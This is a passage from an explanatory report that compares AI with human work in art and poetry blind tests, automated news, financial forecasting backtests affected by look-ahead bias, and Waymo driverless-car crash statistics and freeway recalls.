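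### What a label changes

To measure the label effect, researchers show the same work to two groups. They tell one group that a person made it and the other that a machine did, then compare the ratings. Because the work is the same, any difference beyond chance must come from the label.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed Porter and Machery's similar experiment on poetry. Its 696 participants each rated ten poems on a seven-point scale. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson and two later poets, and ChatGPT 3.5 had written the other five in the styles of other poets. Readers who believed that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher, on average, than readers who believed that an AI program had. The label identified the author as both human and a known poet, so the effect of believing only that a human wrote the poems may be smaller.

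The same experiment shows how much labels can affect the result. A third group of 230 readers, who were not told who wrote the poems, gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18, a lead of 1.12 points for the AI. If the effects of text and label add together, accurate labels would cut that lead to about 0.31. The choice of poets also favored the AI, because general readers are likely to find ChatGPT's verse easier to follow than Chaucer's or T. S. Eliot's.

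The label effect was also large in the calm-music comparison. When Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri labelled the tracks correctly, 41% of listeners preferred Suno's. When they swapped the labels, 72% preferred Suno's track, which they thought was the human one. The labels made no significant difference to which music people found more effective. That may be because people notice whether a track calms them, whoever they think composed it, though a study of this size could also have missed a modest effect.

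*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reviews several other music experiments that found a label effect and several that found none. Shank and colleagues found that an AI label lowered ratings of classical excerpts but not of electronic music, perhaps because people expect electronic music to sound artificial. Déguernel and colleagues found a bias against AI among Irish folk musicians, for whom tradition is important. Stammer and colleagues also had 178 people listen to generated music, and of the listeners' characteristics, general attitude to AI best predicted how much they liked it. The label effect probably varies with the kind of work and the audience.

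Hiding the label doesn't fully remove the problem, because people still guess whether a human or an AI made the work. In Alexander's test, respondents judged their favourite picture human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues found this tendency for all 50 pictures, and it was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human ones. They compared each person's judgement of their favourite with that person's other judgements and with other people's judgements of the same picture, so the tendency can't be explained by some viewers calling most pictures human-made or by some pictures looking human-made to most viewers.

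This pattern has at least two possible explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Alexander asked for favourites after all the other judgements, so either explanation is possible. The same pattern appeared in the poetry experiment, where readers rated each poem before guessing its author, but they might already have suspected who or what wrote it while reading.

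If the first explanation is even partly right, a machine's success in a blind test may depend on people mistaking its work for a person's. Of the 34 listeners who preferred Suno's calm track when the tracks were unlabelled, 32 thought it was the human one. In Alexander's comparison, 47% of people who said they loathed AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed a human had made it. They could consistently say that they liked the picture partly because they thought a person was behind it, and that they would like it less if they knew otherwise, although the result is sometimes used to embarrass them.

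A blind test is therefore the right way to compare the works themselves, but a test of whether audiences will accept work labeled as AI-made has to show them the label.

### Reports of matches and markets

Experiments with readers of news began earlier, when most automated reports came from systems that filled in prepared sentences, as StatsMonkey did. *Automated Journalism* (Graefe and Bohlken, 2020) combined the results of 12 experiments involving 4,473 readers in total. Eight used sports reports, six used financial news, and some used both.

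Graefe and Bohlken separated the effect of an article's text from the effect of its byline. To measure the effect of the text, they used comparisons in which readers saw an article by either a journalist or a program and did not know which had written it. To measure the effect of the byline, they used comparisons in which readers saw the same article under different bylines. They expressed each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. A *d* of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

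| What readers rated | Advantage of a journalist's text (*d*) | Advantage of a journalist's byline (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Quality | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Readability | 3.8 | 1.8 |

When readers saw each article with its true byline, the human advantage in readability was even greater, with a *d* of 5.1. If ratings follow a bell curve, even a *d* of 3.8 means that more than 99.9% of readers of the human articles rated them above the average for the automated ones.

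One of the 12 experiments provides a check. Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2016), in *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*, gave 986 German readers one report on a second-division soccer match and one on a carmaker's shares. They varied both the real author and the byline. These were the average readability ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Real author | Byline | Soccer | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
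| Journalist | Journalist | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Journalist | Algorithm | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Algorithm | Journalist | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 2.1 | 2.3 |

With true bylines, the journalist's soccer report scored 0.9 points higher than the program's, and the journalist's finance report scored 0.5 points higher. To convert these gaps to *d*, we can estimate the standard deviation from the experiment's published standard errors. These are about 0.06 for groups of about 230 people, and multiplying 0.06 by the square root of 230 gives a standard deviation of about 0.9. The journalist's advantage is then a *d* of about 1.0 for soccer and a little under 0.6 for finance, far below 5.1.

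A *d* of 5.1 would be impossible with this spread of ratings, because it would require a gap of 4.6 points and the top and bottom of the scale are only four points apart. The experiment's own statistical analysis gives effects equivalent to a *d* of about 0.56 for the text and 0.22 for the byline, which is consistent with the smaller numbers.

The other experiments might have found much larger differences, but only if nearly every reader found one article delightful and the other dreadful. A calculation error seems more likely. For example, using standard errors in place of standard deviations for a group of 230 would make the result about 15 times too large. The published averages aren't enough to tell whether this happened. It is safer to conclude that readers found the journalists' reports moderately more readable, and to ignore the size of the effect in the meta-analysis.

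Graefe and Bohlken warned against drawing conclusions from the text effects, because the human articles in those experiments may have been better than the automated ones. They also pointed out that readability may matter less in routine reports, whose readers often just want the facts.

In the raw ratings, even the journalists' soccer report, when correctly credited to a journalist, only reached the middle of the scale for readability. Readers rated the program's reports as more credible than the journalists', whichever byline they saw. A dull but reliable text may be good enough for an account of a second-division match.

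The byline effect was also small in later work. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024) combined 30 experiments and found that a machine byline slightly lowered credibility but had no overall effect on how people evaluated the news. It did lower evaluations of news about social or political topics, and of articles that a machine had actually written.

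These results don't show how readers would judge match reports by modern language models, which compose their own sentences, unlike the systems in the older experiments. That can make a large difference. Readers in the soccer experiment enjoyed the human text more, but readers in the poetry experiment rated ChatGPT's poems higher. But poems and match reports are different kinds of writing, and a match report has to get facts such as the score right. A fair test of a language model's report would have to check its accuracy as well as how much readers enjoy it.

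### Originality, bodies of work and briefs

A judge who sees one picture can't tell whether its maker invented anything. Most of the best-loved AI pictures in Alexander's test were in the Impressionist style, which painters developed in the nineteenth century. The most popular of all was a riverside café. A viewer may honestly prefer it to Gauguin's village, but Gauguin is important partly because he helped to change how people painted. A skilled human imitator might also beat him in a vote without having changed anything about painting.

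AI could still be original. Alexander's set included a strange generated bird in a style he had never seen from a human artist. Someone would have to search earlier art for something similar to find out whether it was new, which can't be learned by asking 11,000 people whether a human made it.

In blind tests, people also judge works one at a time, whereas they usually see many works by the same artist or newspaper. Alexander suggests that those who hate AI art may be tired of thousands of images in the same house style. A set of 50 pictures chosen for their variety would hide that sameness. His artist friend compared generated pictures to cheap, adequate meals of rehydrated powder, which are convenient once but maddening when every host serves them. Graefe and colleagues thought that readers might also tire of automated news once the novelty wore off. Researchers could test this by giving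 judges 20 works from each maker and asking which set they want more of.

Finally, most commissioned work has to satisfy a client. Gajewska describes a test, proposed by the computer scientist Mark Riedl, that comes closer to this. A judge chooses a type of work and sets criteria in ordinary language, such as a story that includes certain events. The machine must produce something the judge accepts as meeting them, and a referee checks that the request would be realistic for an average person. In the large blind tests of songs and pictures, by contrast, people submitted work they already liked, and nobody checked whether it was what they had asked for.

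The experiment with calm and upbeat tracks is the closest to a commission, because the producer and Suno worked from the same written brief. But listeners judged the results, not the client who wrote the brief, and neither the producer nor Suno had to revise anything. A client might have asked for the same melody with a quieter piano, or for a version 20 seconds shorter that still ended properly. An illustrator may have to draw the same character on 30 pages. A person or machine that can make one attractive piece may still be unable to meet such demands.

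## Tests on past data: forecasting company earnings and share prices

Financial analysts, unlike songwriters, make forecasts that turn out to be right or wrong. Each analyst follows a group of companies, usually by reading their accounts and questioning their managers. They forecast each company's earnings (its profit, often stated per share), set a price target for the shares and write a report advising clients to buy or sell. Fund managers use these reports, among other sources, to choose which shares to hold.

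Researchers have mostly tested AI on forecasting earnings, setting price targets and choosing shares, because databases contain decades of human results for comparison. They have tested it much less on the reading and writing involved in this work.

### Replaying a fund manager's decisions

Most of the evidence comes from backtests. In one of the most striking, Ed deHaan, an accounting professor at Stanford, and three colleagues created an "AI analyst" and let it alter the portfolios of about 3,300 mutual funds, as Walsh (2025) describes. The AI was a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the data. With the help of the summary in CXO Advisory's *Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), we can set out the backtest in steps:

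1. Pick a year, say 1995, and put aside all data from later.
2. Train the random forest on the earlier years, using 170 variables from public sources such as accounts, share prices and analysts' forecasts.
3. Take a real fund's holdings at the start of a quarter and let the program change some of them.
4. Compare what the altered portfolio and the real one earned over the next three months.
5. Repeat this every quarter. At the end of each year, add that year to the training data and train the program again.

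From 1990 to 2020, 93% of the altered portfolios beat the human managers' own, according to Fortune (2025). They earned an average of $17.1 million more per quarter in alpha (return beyond the market's). DeHaan's team thought this was too good to be true and spent a year looking for a mistake, but didn't find one.

The program had no data from the future, but its designers had hindsight. Random forests became a standard method only after 2001, so no manager could have used one in 1990, and a researcher choosing variables today knows which ones later studies found useful. The result is strong evidence that public information was worth more than the managers got out of it, but weaker evidence that anyone could have done better at the time. The program also edited portfolios that people had already built, so the backtest doesn't show how well it would have done alone.

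### Price targets and the direction of earnings

Two earlier studies compared machines with analysts instead of fund managers. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained a program on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. Its share price forecasts beat those of most analysts. It did best when there was a lot of clear, public information about a company. Analysts did better when they needed to know how an industry or institution works, for example when a company was in financial distress or most of its value lay in intangible assets such as patents and brands.

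The better-known comparison used a general-purpose model. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a company's balance sheet and income statement, without any text, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the next year. They compared its answers with the median forecast that analysts issued in the month after the accounts came out, which they counted as a prediction of a rise or a fall. The comparison with analysts covered 39,533 yearly results from 3,152 companies between 1983 and 2021.

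In the study, the analysts were right 53% of the time and GPT-4 60%. A specialised neural network trained on the same two statements also reached 60%, though on a larger sample of companies. GPT-4 reached 60% only when the prompt told it to identify trends, calculate financial ratios and reason from them as an analyst would. With a simple question, it scored 52%. The analysts' accuracy rose to 57% for forecasts made four to six months after the accounts, when they had more information.

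However, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev have temporarily withdrawn the paper, because one of them found inconsistencies in the data and analyses while trying to replicate the results. They also withdrew an earlier paper on ChatGPT and company disclosures, after a co-author tried to replicate it and the results did not support its findings. Until they finish their review, the comparison of 60% with 53% shouldn't count as evidence that language models outperform analysts, though it may turn out to be roughly right.

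### How a language model can know the outcome

When researchers retrain a random forest every year, they use only data from before the period it forecasts. A language model is trained on text published up to its cut-off date, which includes articles about what happened to share prices. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) gives the example of a model with a 2025 cut-off, whose training text covered the rise of NVIDIA, Microsoft and Netflix between 2010 and 2020. If such a model picks NVIDIA in a backtest that starts in 2012, the choice may reflect good analysis of the company or just recall of the outcome.

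Researchers still publish backtests on such periods. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Financial Analysts*, reported that a language model that took account of each company's sector earned superior returns on S&P 500 shares, but the test covered 2012 to 2021. *Caution Ahead* (2023) concluded that look-ahead bias may explain a considerable share of language models' apparent predictive power in finance. It also found that the models reasoned poorly with numbers, which is probably much less true of the leading models of 2026.

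One remedy is to hide the names and dates. Kim and his co-authors did this in the withdrawn paper, and reported that GPT-4 could not guess the company or the year from the figures alone. Text is harder to disguise than figures. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) cites experiments by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which the model still recalled past values when they hid details or told it to ignore later events.

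Hiding company names can also change the score by removing "distraction", in which a model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of a particular news story. Glasserman and Lin (2024) distinguish this from look-ahead bias in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. Hiding the name removes both, so if the score rises, as it did in some of their tests, look-ahead bias may still have been present but had a smaller effect than distraction.

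### Asking for the answer without the question

Gao's team measured memory directly by giving the model Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and asking whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Its recall score, between 0 and 1, was the sum of the probabilities it gave to "up" and "down". Since the prompt contained no news, a high score had to come from training.

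Kodak is the clearest example. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%. Across more than 91,000 combinations of company and day between 2012 and 2023, the average recall score was 0.41. In 2024, after the model's training cut-off, the average was less than 0.00001.

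The team then had the model read real headlines and classify each as bad, neutral or good for the share price. Their statistical model estimates how much the next day's return rises with each step up that scale:

- When the recall score is 0, each step goes with a return 0.14 percentage points higher.
- When it is 1, the figure is 0.14 + 0.16, or about 0.30 percentage points.

So the headlines seemed about twice as informative on days the model fully remembered. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because large price movements attract more coverage, which makes them easier to remember, and they also make correct forecasts more profitable. The 2024 data can't separate these explanations, because the recall score was close to zero for every company.

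But the model had some real ability on the 2024 data, where it could not have memorized any of the outcomes. Each step up the scale went with a return 0.44 percentage points higher. Gao and colleagues got a similar result when the model used transcripts of calls between companies and investors to predict how much the companies would invest. Its forecasts were still informative after the cut-off, but the extra accuracy associated with memory was no longer statistically significant.

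### Models that have read only the past

A more expensive remedy is to train a model only on text from before a cut-off date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages collected by the end of that year. Each model then judged the following year's headlines. The researchers simulated buying shares with good news and short-selling those with bad news (borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less). For comparison, they had the 2024 model judge the headlines from all years, most of which predated its cut-off.

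The measure of performance was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much returns vary, scaled to a year. The models without knowledge of later years achieved 3.20, and the model with that knowledge achieved 3.65. Look-ahead bias therefore raised the ratio by about 14%, a real distortion that still leaves most of the result intact. But these models had only 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models memorize more of their training data, so the bias in a leading commercial model could be much greater.

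The simplest check is to test a model only on events after its training cut-off. In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) had language models manage a portfolio of five large technology shares for six months in 2021, which their training data covered, and for six months in late 2024. Holding the five shares throughout would have earned about 25% in each period. The table shows each strategy's return relative to that, in percentage points.

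| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The models lost nearly all their advantage, and in 2024 none of the three did as well as the old rule of buying whatever has recently gone up. That fits look-ahead bias, but random trading, which can't have this bias, also did 10 points worse in the second period. The test covered only five shares and two half-years, so some of the models' decline could be due to chance. Benhenda also tested commercial models designed to have no knowledge of events after January 2020, and their results barely changed between the periods.

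*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* describes this as a trap, because long backtests mislead and the clean period after a model's training cut-off is too short for firm conclusions. To distinguish a strategy's average return from zero at the usual 5% level, its annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years must be roughly 2. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most fund managers, therefore needs about four years of data. By then, the developers would probably have replaced the model several times. With six months of data, the ratio would have to be about 2.8.

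The same paper proposes a way to keep the long backtest. The method prompts the model to answer from memory, then subtracts that answer's influence from the answer the model gives after reading the evidence. This doesn't require retraining, but how well it works depends on how fully the prompt brings out what the model remembers.

These checks show that language models can extract some information from news without relying on information about later events. None of the checks included human analysts, so they don't show that the models do this better than professionals.

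### Why a good forecast may earn nothing

An accurate forecast is profitable only if the share price doesn't already reflect it. Suppose a share will be worth $104 if the company's earnings rise next year and $96 if they fall. Traders think the two are equally likely, so the share costs $100. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time predicts a rise and buys. On average she makes 0.6 × $4 − 0.4 × $4, or 80 cents. If buying and selling cost 30 cents in total, she keeps 50 cents. A rival who is right 53% of the time would make 24 cents before costs and lose 6 cents after them.

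If other traders get the same program and all believe there is a 60% chance of a rise, they will bid the price up to $100.80 (0.6 × $104 + 0.4 × $96) before she can buy. She will then gain $3.20 when she is right and lose $4.80 when she is wrong.

| Chance of a rise that the price reflects | Share price | Average profit before costs | Average profit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100.00 | $0.80 | $0.50 |
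| 55% | $100.40 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 60% | $100.80 | $0.00 | −$0.30 |

She is right 60% of the time in every row. A program can therefore be better than analysts at forecasting earnings and still be useless for choosing shares. DeHaan acknowledged that the Stanford program's advantage would largely disappear if every investor used it.

Costs matter most to strategies that trade often. The simulated portfolio from the dated language models earned an average of 0.73% a day before costs. If an investor replaces all the shares daily, they must buy and sell one set and short-sell and buy back another, so a cost of about 0.18% per trade would use up the whole return. Trading in small companies can easily cost more. CXO Advisory's *AIs for Financial Statement Analysis?* points out that the trading results in the withdrawn GPT-4 paper were also calculated before costs.

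### Funds that trade real money

Records of real funds avoid most of these problems, because a fund can't use future news when it trades. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Chen, Sialm and Xu of 7,896 US hedge funds between 2005 and 2024. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for prediction and trading.

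Before 2017, AI-driven funds earned about half a percentage point a month more than other funds, or roughly 6% a year. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Early adopters lost their advantage too. Over the whole period, AI-driven funds beat other funds run by the same firm by about 0.35 points a month, so better firms adopting AI first probably doesn't fully explain the earlier advantage.

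The advantage may have faded because rivals learned to use the same signals, but the study doesn't prove this. The AI-driven funds' returns were less correlated with each other than those of other funds, so they weren't all making the same trades. Some of the "non-AI" funds may have used similar methods without mentioning them, which would narrow the measured gap. Most AI-driven investing was also in funds that bet on broad economic trends, so the results are only indirect evidence about the analysis of individual companies.

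*AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment* (Huang and You, 2026) provides more direct evidence that share prices come to reflect the information AI gathers. When mutual funds adopted AI, they gathered more information about companies' near-term results and less about their long-term prospects. Share prices then reflected near-term earnings better and long-term prospects worse. In the example above, the better near-term information would move the price from $100 towards $100.80. That leaves less profit for the next AI that forecasts next year's earnings, but possibly more for a person who can judge how a company will be doing in ten years.

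AI might still replace a fund manager without outperforming one. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) used machine learning to predict the direction of 71% of trades by mutual fund managers from the managers' past behaviour. A program that copied a manager perfectly would earn the same returns, and the fund wouldn't have to pay the manager's salary.

There is less evidence about the rest of an analyst's work. In *AI can't read an investor deck* (May 2026), Chauhan, Sinha and colleagues tested leading models on tasks from earnings analysis, deal evaluation and investor decks, the slides companies present to investors. They found that the models fell meaningfully short of what the work requires, and concluded that fears for analysts' jobs were premature. They work for Mercor, which sells human expertise to AI developers and so benefits from such gaps. Developers have since released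 stronger models.

### When analysts and machines do better together

Cao's team also built a hybrid by adding analysts' forecasts to their program's inputs. They report in IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) that the hybrid beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and was better than the program alone in most years. It also made far fewer extreme errors.

An analyst can improve the forecasts of a more accurate program if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the program's price forecasts have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10% and the analyst's 12%, and neither is too high or too low on average. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of about 9.5%, lower than either alone. If the correlation is 0.9, because both rely on the same accounts, the average has a typical error of about 10.7%, which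 is worse than the program's own.

The analysts in the study were most likely to contribute when they knew something the documents lacked, as with distressed companies and intangible assets. They had less to add about large companies with long, clear accounts. Analysts also caught up with the program once they had "alternative data", meaning information from outside company accounts, such as satellite images or card payments. But they caught up only if their employers had invested in AI, so part of their improvement came from AI.

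The hybrid used forecasts that analysts had already published, so no analyst had to work alongside the program. But it would lose that input if banks dismissed the analysts because the program was more accurate on average. Cao's program was much less capable than the language models of 2026, which can read documents and search for news. These models may now supply some of what the analysts used to add, but a backtest on the years before their training cut-offs can't measure how much.

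## Safety records of driverless cars

A driverless car's crash record, like a fund's real returns, comes from actual work, so knowledge of the future can't inflate it. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the largest record. Its taxis operate in several American cities, and by June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance. But in November 2026, California barred them from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo and California could both be right, because they were judging different roads and different kinds of mistake.

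### How a driverless car works

A Waymo car uses cameras to pick up colours and signs, radar to measure how fast things are moving, and lidar to measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Engineers have long argued over whether cameras alone would be enough, and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) argues that they would not. Software uses the combined readings to model the surrounding vehicles, people and obstacles, predicts where each might go in the next few seconds, and plans a path that avoids them. It repeats this many times a second. If a cyclist is approaching a parked van, for example, the software may predict that she will swing out to pass it, and slow the car before she does.

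When the car encounters a confusing situation, it can contact a staff member, who provides information about the scene while the software keeps driving. The crash record therefore reflects the performance of both the software and the staff. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, prefers to call such driving "highly automated" rather than autonomous (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

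Driverless cars are about as clear a case of narrow AI as exists today. Engineers class Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means they drive without human supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within a set area. A Level 5 car, which could drive under all conditions, does not exist yet. The Level 2 systems in many private cars need an alert human driver, so their crash records reflect how safely the human and the system drive together.

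However, developers have begun to include general-purpose models in the design. In 2025 Waymo described a component meant to interpret rare scenes, which it had trained using Google's general-purpose model Gemini and then adjusted with driving data. For instance, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lane beside it may be clear but still a bad place to drive.

### Making the comparison fair

A crash rate is crashes divided by miles driven, but companies and ordinary motorists count crashes differently. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report nearly any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Motorists report much less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and raises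 the human injury rate to allow for the missing reports. If 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, the correction multiplies the human rate by 100/68, or about 1.47.

Crashes are more frequent in dense city centres than in suburbs, so Waymo compares its cars with human crash records from the counties where they operate, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a comparison.

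Comparisons of crash rates should also count crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both human drivers and driverless cars. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. If a driverless car goes 100 miles and collides with somebody else's car, its rate is also one in 100, but comparing that with one in 200 would make it seem twice as dangerous as a human driver.

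### Waymo's own figures

The table shows how many vehicles per million miles were in a crash that injured anyone, whoever was at fault, through June 2026.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
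| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Over 271.3 million miles, these rates amount to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance matters little, and a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 79% to 85%. The correction for unreported crashes matters more, because without it the human rate would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction to 74%.

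Waymo's cars had about 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about three when 58 were expected. With so few crashes, the count could easily have been one or eight by chance, so the confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo's advantage was greatest at intersections, where its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. It had only 48% fewer rear-end collisions, 88 compared with 169, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over being hit from behind.

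### An insurers' institute counts again

Waymo's researchers developed these methods and published them in scientific journals, and the company lets anyone download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, did its own count of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. It used a different method, but it relied on Waymo's figures for miles driven, and two of its three researchers had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo staff.

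Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened on private property, involved a person driving the car, or weren't really crashes, which left 736. They read the written account of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not been covered in expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

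This method doesn't require guessing how many crashes people fail to report, but it depends on the researchers' judgement. They counted every uncertain case against the driverless cars.

Their main result takes only a few lines to work out:

- Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million.
- Human drivers had 900,509 in about 221,992 million miles, or 4.06 per million.
- The rate ratio is 1.28 ÷ 4.06, or 0.32, which means 68% fewer crashes.

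The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller count, 64. In a standard approximation, the limits of the 95% confidence interval are the ratio divided and multiplied by *e* to the power of 1.96/√64, or about 1.28. This gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.40. At the upper limit, Waymo's cars would still have crashed 60% less often.

For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. That agreement is reassuring but partly lucky, because the two methods give very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, the IIHS figure is 1.27 human-driven vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's is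 weighted mostly towards the busy streets its cars use.

Waymo's cars did better than people in San Francisco by either method, but the size of the difference depends considerably on which method is used. By the IIHS count, the cars had 76% fewer injury crashes, not 90%, and only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. The 35% figure is based on just 25 Waymo crashes, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 56%. Waymo's comparison is fairer in principle, because its cars did not drive in the suburbs during those years, but it depends more on modelling.

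### Deaths are too rare to compare

Teoh's team found no fatal crashes involving Level 4 cars in the period they studied. If a car's true rate of fatal crashes is *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e* to the power of −*rn*. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

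Waymo's 50 million miles therefore put the upper limit on its fatal crash rate at 3 ÷ 50, or 0.06 per million miles. Human drivers in the same study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate of 0.022 per million. Waymo's cars could have had a rate nearly three times as high as that and still have had no fatal crashes. At exactly the human rate, they would have had about one chance in three of no fatal crashes, because the expected number was only 1.1. Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the upper limit down to the human rate.

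Waymo has since driven much farther than that, but the rule needs adjusting if any deaths have occurred. The 3 becomes 4.7 with one fatal crash and 6.3 with two. The limits over 271 million miles would then be 0.017 and 0.023 per million miles, just below and just above the human rate, so a single fatal crash could change the conclusion. Waymo considers its mileage too small to judge deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries.

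The company's other evidence about deaths comes from simulations. Its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like a backtest, the simulations use cases with known outcomes, and they can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

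### Empty seats and average drivers

Some of the reduction in injuries is due to empty cars rather than driving skill. In 31 of the 64 crashes that the IIHS counted, nobody was in the Waymo car to be hurt. But empty cars are probably a minor part of the explanation, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. By Waymo's figures, crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

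Waymo's cars are also newer than most. In a study covering 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and still had 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

The human crash rates include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This makes them the right comparison for estimating what happens when a robotaxi replaces a typical driver, but it doesn't show that the software drives better than an alert, sober and experienced person. Researchers can't easily test that, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. Waymo has compared its software with an ideally attentive driver in individual traffic conflicts, but not by crash rate.

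Other differences between Waymo's driving and people's are hard to adjust for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of crashes by human drivers. If Waymo's cars drive mostly on slow streets, their crashes should be milder. But 41% of the Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for people, which suggests that the cars do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Only an implausible combination of such differences could fully account for a reduction of two thirds or more.

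Reimer raises a different problem, which is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Most of those miles are recent, but a total that covers several years could still hide a new fault.

### Closed lanes, school buses and floods

California banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways over failures that did not appear in the crash figures. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company paused its freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*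 (2026).

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways on November 11, citing the danger to construction workers. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit, but it also paused freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

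Waymo's defence is weaker than it sounds, because three entries into a closure without a collision are too few to show that the risk is low. By the same reasoning that gives the limit for deaths, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 63%. It is probably far lower, since the sensors that detect people go on working.

Waymo issued two more recalls later in November, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped while police directed traffic by hand. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane fault.

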